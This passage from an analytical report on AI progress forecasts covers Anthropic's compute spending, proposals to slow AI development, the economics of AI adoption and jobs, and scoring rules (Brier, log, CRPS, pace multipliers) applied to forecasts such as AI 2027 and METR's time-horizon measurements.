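The years after that depend on growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the models, so it could keep selling Claude even if investors stopped funding it. But it would have to cut research,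 which produces better models and takes at least 66% of its computing budget.

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a loss of funding at the end of 2026 would mostly reduce the capacity that arrives from late 2027 onwards. That would put thresholds dated 2028 at more risk than those dated 2027. Companies with less cash might have to cut back sooner.

### Slowing down on purpose

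In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Support for a slowdown has not yet produced a visible one. METR was measuring a doubled pace at Anthropic when Amodei's essay came out. The company has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside it, but according to Mowshowitz it will slow development only if the whole industry does. Its safety policy also recommends stricter measures for everyone, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Binding rules in the United States don't look close either. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid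 Slowdown Calls* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Different kinds of slowdown would affect different thresholds. If companies agreed to delay releases, products that anyone can buy would arrive later than forecast, but AC and SAR could still arrive on time inside a laboratory. A limit on training or on automated research would delay AC and SAR too. If progress only fell from the doubled pace back to the old one, a 12-month wait would become 24 months, enough to move a threshold from late 2027 to late 2028.

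The AI Futures Project's probabilities exclude all of this by design. If "likely" means a 65% chance of SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to delay SAR until 2028 or later, the overall chance of SAR in 2027 is 52%. Comparing the project's forecast with an unconditional one first requires this adjustment, using the reader's own view of how likely governments and companies are to act.

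## From ability to economic effect

A deliberate slowdown would delay advances in what AI can do. Even without a slowdown, AI's effects on revenue, hours, jobs and output can come late, because they depend on employers using it.

### What has to happen in between

Employers need a system they can rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor call a system reliable if it behaves the same way from one run to the next, copes with small disturbances and fails predictably. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports their finding that OpenAI's models of late 2025 were not much more reliable than those of 18 months earlier, despite rapid gains in ability. Those models are now a year old, so the finding may not hold for today's.

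If an AI system is unreliable, someone has to check its work, and someone has to answer for the mistakes that get through. A single invented court case can get a legal brief thrown out. Liability for an AI's errors is often unclear, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance limit what AI may do, regardless of its ability.

Companies also have to reorganise. Their records may be scattered across dozens of programs in formats that don't match. Somebody has to connect the AI to those records, decide which results need review, and find other work for the staff whose time it frees up. Finally, the AI has to be worth its price. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's latest survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

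### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to write a memo by hand. With AI, the lawyer checks a draft and redoes it if it isn't good enough. Leaving out the minute or two it takes to write the request, the average saving is

$$\text{time saved} = h - c - (1-p)\,r$$

where *h* is the time by hand, *c* the checking time, *p* the AI's success rate and *r* the time to redo a failed draft. If redoing a memo takes the full two hours, the results are:

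| Success rate | Checking time | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 minutes | 54 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 80% | 100 minutes | 124 minutes | −4 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes | 106 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 101 minutes | 19 minutes |

Checking might take 30 minutes if the lawyer already knows the facts. If the lawyer has to open and read every case the memo cites, it might take 100 minutes, and using AI then wastes time even though four drafts in five are fine. When redoing a failed draft takes as long as doing the job by hand, AI saves time only if checking takes a smaller share of that time than the AI's success rate. Here the share is 83% and the success rate is 80%.

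Making the model more reliable saves the lawyer less time than making its work faster to check. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% gains 23 minutes per memo, while cutting the checking time from 100 minutes to 30 gains 70. Checking fewer memos gains even more. At a 99% success rate, the lawyer saves 19 minutes per memo when checking every one and 110 when checking one in ten. About one memo in 110 would then go out with a mistake, which may be acceptable for internal notes but not for court filings. So AI's economic effect could stay small through several generations of better models and then grow quickly once employers feel safe skipping most of the checks.

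### How many people use it

In the Census Bureau's newest survey, 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago. In late 2023 they overestimated growth, expecting the share to rise by more than a quarter in six months when it rose by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a government working paper.

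Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026. A chart that goes from 10% to 25% without marking the change therefore exaggerates the growth, though a rise from under 20% to 25% within a year is still fast.

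The survey measures what share of businesses use AI, but not how much each one uses it. A florist who writes adverts with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that runs thousands of agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 study of the same survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

In August 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* put the figures for February at 50%, 28% and 13%. Daily use ranges from 44% in technology to 8% in the industry where it is least common.

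In May, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. The 65% figure is weak evidence that AI saves time, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Profit, output and revenue

McKinsey's survey shows a similar gap between productivity and profit. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. The 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%. An employee who saves an hour a day adds nothing to profit unless the company sells more or pays for fewer hours. The 37% is based on respondents' own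 judgement and includes those who reported even a tiny contribution. Only about 6% said AI had a significant effect and contributed at least 5% of profit.

US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the average since late 2019 as 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth in the last year was no faster than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT was released.

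A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each got 10% more done, total output per hour would rise by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is less than the Bureau's latest revision to a single quarter's growth rate, from 1.4% to 2.1%. Wan and colleagues cite forecasts from both ends of the range. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade, which would be too little to detect in the yearly figures. Amodei thinks AI could allow growth of 10–20% a year, which would be obvious in those figures and hasn't started.

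GDP can also rise because companies are building AI, whether or not anyone finds it useful. Lichtenberg reports that AI hardware investment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of US GDP. Forecasters who predict that AI will raise growth should state whether they are counting data centres.

AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay, and is growing much faster than anything in the national statistics. Anthropic's share filing implies that it took in more in the third quarter of 2026 ($16.8 billion) than in the first half of the year ($16.4 billion). At the third-quarter rate, its yearly revenue would be about 0.13% of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay in wages. Goldman Sachs estimates that the big cloud companies need roughly $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting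 Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). But revenue is a poor measure of benefit, because some customers are paying for experiments that will fail and others would pay several times the price if they had to.

### Jobs

Counts of layoffs blamed on AI are the most quoted job figures, but they are probably the least useful. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). These swings do not reflect changes in AI's abilities. The counts depend on which reasons employers choose to give, and they leave out vacancies that employers don't fill.

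Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't is more informative. In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, 11% of those using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Companies have also overestimated how soon they would cut staff. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

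The best study of occupations exposed to AI, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Since November 2022, employment in the sample had grown by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so layoff counts would miss most of the gap.

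The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim that AI caused it. If the gap kept widening by four percentage points a year, it would be just under 30% at the end of 2028. Even if AI caused all of that, it would be well short of the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned of in 2025.

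### Whether adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and history gives them some support. As Tawil recounts, factory owners took more than 40 years to redesign their buildings around electricity, and computers took decades to affect productivity statistics. Reliable self-driving cars took more than 20 years because engineers had to find and handle rare situations. Software already does much of the office work that was easy to automate, and the remaining work often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

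AI could already do more than people use it for. Wan and colleagues estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. For 79% of the tasks where they predict such savings, people make little use of Claude. They had AI models simulate workers to get these estimates, which may overstate the time saved, and the figure for Claude leaves out workers' use of other chatbots.

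People who expect faster change think electricity is the wrong comparison. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use it, whereas companies already have the email, shared files and video calls that a remote worker needs. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do everything such a worker does, could use the same tools. It would work day and night, and companies that refused to use it would have to compete with new ones that did. Patel similarly thinks companies would take on a capable AI worker faster than they hire people.

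This argument answers the point about reorganisation well but the one about liability less well, because an AI that can find its way around a company's files still can't hold a medical licence or be sued for malpractice. It also assumes that AI will become reliable. An AI remote worker whose every memo needed a 100-minute check would save the employer almost nothing, so this dispute about adoption is partly about ability.

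Call centres are a useful early case because the work is remote and often scripted, and needs no professional licence. Infobae reports that Goldman Sachs found US call-centre employment was 39% below its trend. Employers may have moved some of those jobs abroad, but the shortfall is far larger than in most work exposed to AI. Across occupations in the US, Canada and France, Goldman found that 10% more exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less employment growth a year.

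To separate the two views by 2028, an AI would first have to pass a demanding work test, such as the one for junior analysts, by the end of 2027. If none does, both sides would expect little economic change. If one does, these signs would distinguish them during 2028:

| What to look for | If adoption takes decades | If AI can drop in |
|---|---|---|
| Time from buying the AI to letting it work unsupervised | Years, with a separate project at each company | Weeks, as with a new employee |
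| How much of its work people check | Nearly all | A small sample |
| New companies compared with old ones | New ones pull far ahead, having nothing to reorganise | Both adopt it quickly |
| Employment in unlicensed remote work | Fewer young recruits, little change for experienced staff | Falls at all ages |

Both sides expect the share of firms using AI to rise, so a rise would not do much to show which side is right. The earliest sign of an economic effect would probably be a fall in how much of AI's work employers check, because they can't save much labour until they stop checking most of it.

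### Flat statistics and passed tests

Flat economic data should lower a forecast of AI's ability more if the forecaster expects employers to adopt AI quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do a junior analyst's job by the end of 2027, and the figures on jobs and productivity for 2028 turn out flat. A forecaster who expects slow adoption might have given flat figures an 80% chance if such an AI existed and 95% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the 50% should fall only to 46%. Someone who expects adoption within months might have given flat figures only a 20% chance if such an AI existed, and should lower the 50% to 17%. So Patel can reasonably treat slow adoption as evidence that AI isn't good enough, while anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the delay can't learn much about AI's ability from the same figures.

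Passing a test is equally weak support for an economic forecast. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval, Tawil notes, and output per hour kept growing at about its usual rate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI passes the analyst test by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 30% chance that employers cut their hiring of analysts by a fifth within a year. The chance of both is 21%. The chance of the hiring cut, whether or not AI passes the test, is somewhat higher, because a company can also cut jobs to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work.

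## Scoring a forecast of several thresholds

A forecaster who gives AI a 70% chance of passing the analyst test may have been right even if AI fails, since 70% forecasts should miss three times in ten. Judging such forecasts requires a rule for scoring each probability against its outcome, and enough outcomes to average the scores.

### Scoring one threshold

The most common rule is the Brier score:

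$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if AI reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if AI reaches the threshold and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The reason for squaring becomes clear when a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The score they should expect is

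$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is zero only if the forecaster states what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. The plain distance between *p* and *y* isn't proper, because someone who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for claiming to be certain.

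The logarithmic score is also strictly proper:

$$\text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score. If AI reaches a threshold that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite log score, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, and their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

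Such mistakes are a risk in this field. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved one, so that forecast scores 0.90 on the Brier rule and 3.0 on the logarithmic rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The scorer should therefore pick the rule before the results come in.

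### Scoring a date or a quantity

Some forecasters give percentiles of a quantity instead of the chance of a single event. The pinball score, also called the quantile score, handles these. For a forecast *x* of the quantile at level *τ*, and an outcome *y*, it is

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x\\ (1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

At the 80th percentile, the penalty for each hour by which the forecast is too low is four times the penalty for each hour by which it is too high. A forecaster therefore does best by giving a number that they think has an 80% chance of being above the outcome.

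In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40. If the outcome is 27 hours, the pinball score penalises the three numbers by 2.4, 1.5 and 2.6 points, an average of 2.2. A vaguer forecast of 5, 24 and 100 hours would have an average penalty of 6.8, because the score penalises needless width as well as error. Most of that penalty comes from the 100, since in hours an overestimate can be far larger than an underestimate. Time horizons grow by doubling, so it makes more sense to score the logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome.

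For a full probability distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

For a forecast of a date, *F(x)* is the stated chance that AI reaches the threshold by date *x*, and the bracketed term is 1 if AI has reached it by then and 0 if not. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as a Brier score added up over every possible cut-off. Here the cut-offs are dates, so in effect the scorer grades the stated chance for every date against whether AI had reached the threshold by then.

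Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 2027 and 2028, and another is certain that AI will reach the threshold at the end of 2027. If it does, the first forecaster's CRPS is 2 months and the second's is 0. If AI reaches the threshold at the end of 2028 instead, their scores are 8 and 12 months. For a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is the size of the error, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes.

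### When each threshold requires the one before

Two forecasters, A and B, estimate the probability that the best public model's 50% time horizon will reach each of three thresholds by the end of 2028. A gives 90% for a work week, 60% for a work month and 35% for a work year. B gives 70%, 30% and 10%. The table shows each forecaster's average Brier score over the three thresholds.

| Longest threshold reached | A | B |
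|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 0.197 |
| Work week | 0.164 | 0.063 |
| Work month | 0.098 | 0.197 |
| Work year | 0.198 | 0.463 |

A will score better than B if AI reaches the work month and worse if it doesn't. Even if A's probabilities are exactly right, AI has a 40% chance of missing the work month. A would need about 20 independent sequences like this one to have a 95% chance of being ahead on average, but the history of AI provides only one.

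A model that can do a year's work has also passed the work-month threshold, so the work-year threshold can't be more likely to be passed than the work-month one. A forecaster who gives the month 40% and the year 50% will score worse, whatever happens, than one who gives both 45%.

This limit applies only if one threshold requires the other. TED-AI, for example, more or less requires a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), since AI research is one of the tasks at which it would beat top experts. But the robots on Altman's list don't require AI that can figure out novel insights.

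The AI Futures Project's members put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, so anyone at the top of that range must give SAR at least 65%. A member who gives SAR 65% and TED-AI 50% implies a 77% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 if SAR does. Readers may find that 77% easier to question than either of the original numbers.

Adding up the scores for separate thresholds can also count one surprise several times. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* shows that a sum of log scores equals the log score for the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent. Suppose AI reaches the work month but not the work year. A gave that result a 25% chance (60% minus 35%) and B gave it 20%, so their log scores for the whole sequence are 1.39 and 1.61. Adding their log scores for the three thresholds instead gives 1.05 and 1.67, which nearly triples the gap.

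The average Brier score is better justified here. *Deep interpretable ensembles* (2022) describes the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes, as a sum of Brier scores for the cumulative probabilities. The scores in the table are that sum divided by three, so they are a fair way to score the sequence as long as the scorer counts it as one result rather than three.

Thresholds that don't strictly require each other still tend to move together, since one good training method could bring several of them forward. If the scores of *n* forecasts have an average correlation *ρ*, their average is about as informative as that of

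$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 thresholds are worth 1.9. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure, which would make them much weaker evidence against the forecasters than their number suggests.

Asking more people doesn't help much with this. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, analysed by Epoch AI, forecasters gave 906 ranges, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 57.7% and 87.0% of the ranges did, depending on the question. The survey had only seven questions, so a single surprise, such as AI companies' fast revenue growth, made dozens of ranges miss together.

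### A poll of METR's staff

In late 2025, METR staff took part in a rough poll about what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The leading result at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

The November measurement by Kinniment and colleagues was 27 hours, above 16 and below 32. The provisional score is

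$$\frac{(1-0.68)^2+(0-0.29)^2}{2}=\frac{0.102+0.084}{2}=0.093$$

That is better than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% to every question, but it isn't final. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours grows to 32 in under four weeks, so a model released in December could still change the second answer.

The choice of test could also change the score. METR got the 27 hours from harder tasks than those its staff knew when they answered the poll, and METR says the January test is unreliable above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that o3's horizon rose by 29% when METR introduced that test. A 19% rise would take the 27 hours past 32. METR also estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths could cut the horizon by about 30%, and perhaps by as much as 60%. The table only illustrates what a similar error would do, because METR made that estimate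 for an older test.

| Assumption about the test | Horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November figure is right | 27 hours | 0.093 |
| The true figure is 30% lower | 19 hours | 0.093 |
| The true figure is 60% lower | 11 hours | 0.273 |
| Another test adds 29%, as happened to o3 | 35 hours | 0.303 |

In the last two rows, the staff score worse than someone who answered 50% to both questions, although the models are the same in every row. The respondents anticipated this problem. They answered on the assumption that METR would still publish something like its existing measure, and on average they gave only about a 60% chance of a clear answer.

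### Comparison with a naive baseline

Beating a coin flip is too easy, because anyone could have extended METR's trend line. A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple rule of that kind:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

A skill of 0 means the forecaster added nothing to the baseline, and a negative skill means they did worse. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Treated as a flat yes-or-no prediction, that means yes to the 16-hour threshold and no to the 32-hour one. This prediction would get a score of 0, which is perfect, if the horizon were 27 hours, and 0.5 if it were 15 or 33 hours.

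A fairer baseline would state probabilities. Suppose it has a median of 19 hours and a typical error (one standard deviation) of one doubling. It then gives a probability of about 60% to reaching 16 hours and 23% to reaching 32, and scores 0.106. METR's staff beat that score by 12%. With a typical error of half a doubling, the probabilities are 69% and 7%, the baseline scores 0.050, and the staff's score is nearly twice as bad. The trend line also had the benefit of Claude Opus 4.5's result, which METR published after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Whether METR's staff showed any skill depends on the typical error chosen for the baseline, and someone who chooses it after seeing the outcome can get either answer.

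### Open deadlines, conditions and disputes

Scoring only the questions that already have answers favours optimists when some deadlines are still in the future, because AI can reach a threshold early, while a "no" becomes final only at the deadline. If ten thresholds have a deadline at the end of 2028, and AI reaches three in 2027, two in 2028 and the rest later, then every question settled by the end of 2027 is a "yes". At that point, a forecaster who gave all ten 90% scores 0.01, and one who gave them 50% scores 0.25. A year later, when all ten questions are settled, their averages are 0.41 and 0.25.

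The solution is to score a question only after its deadline has passed, even if AI settled it early. A forecast of a date can get a partial score by calculating the CRPS only up to today. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) lists threshold-weighted rules, which work this way, among proper scores. If a forecaster gave Automated Coder (AC) a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2029, and it hasn't arrived by January 2028, only the 20% forecast can be scored. It scores 0.04, and the 80% forecast stays open.

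A forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown, like the one for SAR by Lifland and colleagues, needs a rule for deciding whether a slowdown happened. If companies agree to a substantial slowdown in 2027, the scorer should void the forecast. But if one company delays a model by two months over a safety problem, people who expected SAR will be tempted to call that a slowdown, and people who didn't will be tempted to disagree. The forecasters need to say in advance how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count. They should also forecast the chance of a slowdown separately, because a conditional forecast can be excellent even if its condition was never likely to hold.

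Even with a clear rule, a forecast that applies "if nobody slows down" can be conditional or causal. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with an economy that was already bad before voters changed the government. The same problem arises here if fast progress makes companies slow down.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. Without a slowdown by companies, SAR has a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow one. Companies have a 50% chance of slowing down on the fast path, but only a 10% chance on the slow one. If they couldn't slow down, SAR would have a 55% chance overall. But in the cases where they could have slowed down and didn't, AI is more often on the slow path, so SAR has only a 45% chance. The best-scoring forecast for those cases is therefore 45%, but a reader who wants to know how fast AI would advance if companies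 couldn't slow down needs the 55% figure.

Judges can also disagree about what happened. A forecaster who gave OpenAI's research intern threshold a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it counts as met and 0.49 if it doesn't. Publishing both scores is the honest course. In Epoch AI's survey, one question had no answer because OpenAI had dropped the risk category it covered. Another answer changed after publication, when Epoch AI raised the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a computer-use test, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the correction doubled its error. A published record should include the number of questions the judges voided, because otherwise a forecaster who prefers vague questions can have failed forecasts voided and still get credit for the successful ones.

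### The pace multiplier

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a single path with no probabilities, so none of these rules can score it directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, use a pace multiplier instead:

$$\text{pace multiplier}=\frac{\text{actual progress}}{\text{forecast progress over the same period}}$$

For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the forecast 13 points, or a multiplier of 0.19.

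Lifland and Kokotajlo average the multipliers and then stretch the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would mean roughly August 2027 to late 2028. This method assumes that AI will keep progressing at the same fraction of the forecast pace. After also adjusting for the slower growth they expected in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

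The average depends on how the scorer groups the 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging within each category first gives 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower range because they think computing power is less central than what AI can do with it. Their reason is sensible, but another scorer could defend the higher figures.

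The choice of forecast curve made an even bigger difference for time horizons. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The multiplier also depends on the units. If a forecaster expects a horizon to grow from one hour to eight and it reaches four, the multiplier is 0.43 in hours and 0.67 in doublings.

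A mistake about the starting point can look like slow progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and expects that to reach 2. A year later they learn that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.5 at the end. Uplift grew by 0.4, or 80% of the forecast 0.5, but measured from the old starting point it didn't grow at all. The AI Futures Project similarly set its figure for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its trial with developers. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was the main reason the figure for uplift was so low, at 17%.

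The multiplier also ignores confidence. Someone who was 90% sure of the scenario and someone who thought it unlikely would get the same 65%, though the first made a much worse forecast. The multiplier is useful for adjusting a scenario's dates but can't show whose probabilities to trust.

### Revisions nobody could have predicted

A reader doesn't have to wait until 2028 to learn something about a forecaster, because forecasters revise their probabilities along the way. If someone gives SAR 40% today and expects to say 60% in three months, they already have a reason to say more than 40% now. A good forecaster's current probability equals the average of what they expect to say later:

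$$p_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{later}}\,]$$

Upward and downward revisions needn't be equally common. A forecaster waiting for a sudden breakthrough might put the probability at 20%, with a 90% chance of lowering it to 15% next month and a 10% chance of raising it to 65%. The next revision will probably be downwards, but the average change is zero. The formula applies to probabilities and average dates, but only loosely to the median dates that most forecasters publish.

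The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. In 2026 it moved them earlier three times, by about a year and a half in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), slightly in August and a lot in November. Mowshowitz thinks many of the recent revisions, by this group and others, correct an earlier failure to update, and that forecasters should have made much of the change months before. If so, an observer in August could have predicted the direction of November's revision.

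Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence for that charge, because they would happen one time in four if each direction were equally likely every time. The forecasters can also reply that METR's study of Anthropic was new information in November. Mowshowitz answers that the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, but it is reasonable to discount a company's claims until an outsider has checked them. A fairer test would compare each revision with the independent evidence available at the time of the previous one.

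Forecasters can also revise too far. In March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, Cotra guessed that AI would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. Against a result of 27 hours, the January median of 24 is off by less than a fifth of a doubling, while a median of 100 would be off by nearly two doublings. METR's new tasks may not be the ones Cotra had in mind, so this comparison is as provisional as the poll's score. Epoch AI found a smaller overcorrection in its survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was around 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3 and around 10% above it afterwards.

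## How earlier short-range forecasts turned out

Enough forecasts for specific dates in 2025 and 2026 can now be checked that we can compare the people who made them. The forecasters include a careful individual and several chief executives, and they didn't all err in the same direction.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on its 2025 predictions averaged 65% of the forecast pace, and later about 75%, but the pace varied widely from one prediction to another.

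| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Size of the largest training run | Grows | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

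Lifland and Kokotajlo are very unsure of the last row because companies say little about training. The row on company value shows how much a grade depends on its units. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and it took six months to reach $500 billion instead of the forecast two. That is a third of the forecast pace, but only a four-month delay.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. The scenario predicted personal assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to attract users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fits that well. It also predicted coding agents that worked more like employees and took instructions through Slack or Teams. Coding agents did become more autonomous, but few people used them that way. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave credit for the spirit of the prediction, though an independent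 grader might have given only half credit.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with events again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. By November they had concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In the February grades, the speed-up that AI gives researchers had been among the weakest results. If METR's guess about the cause of the acceleration is right, a forecaster who had stretched every date in the scenario by the same factor would have been most wrong about this speed-up, the part that matters most for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

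### The AI 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
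| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
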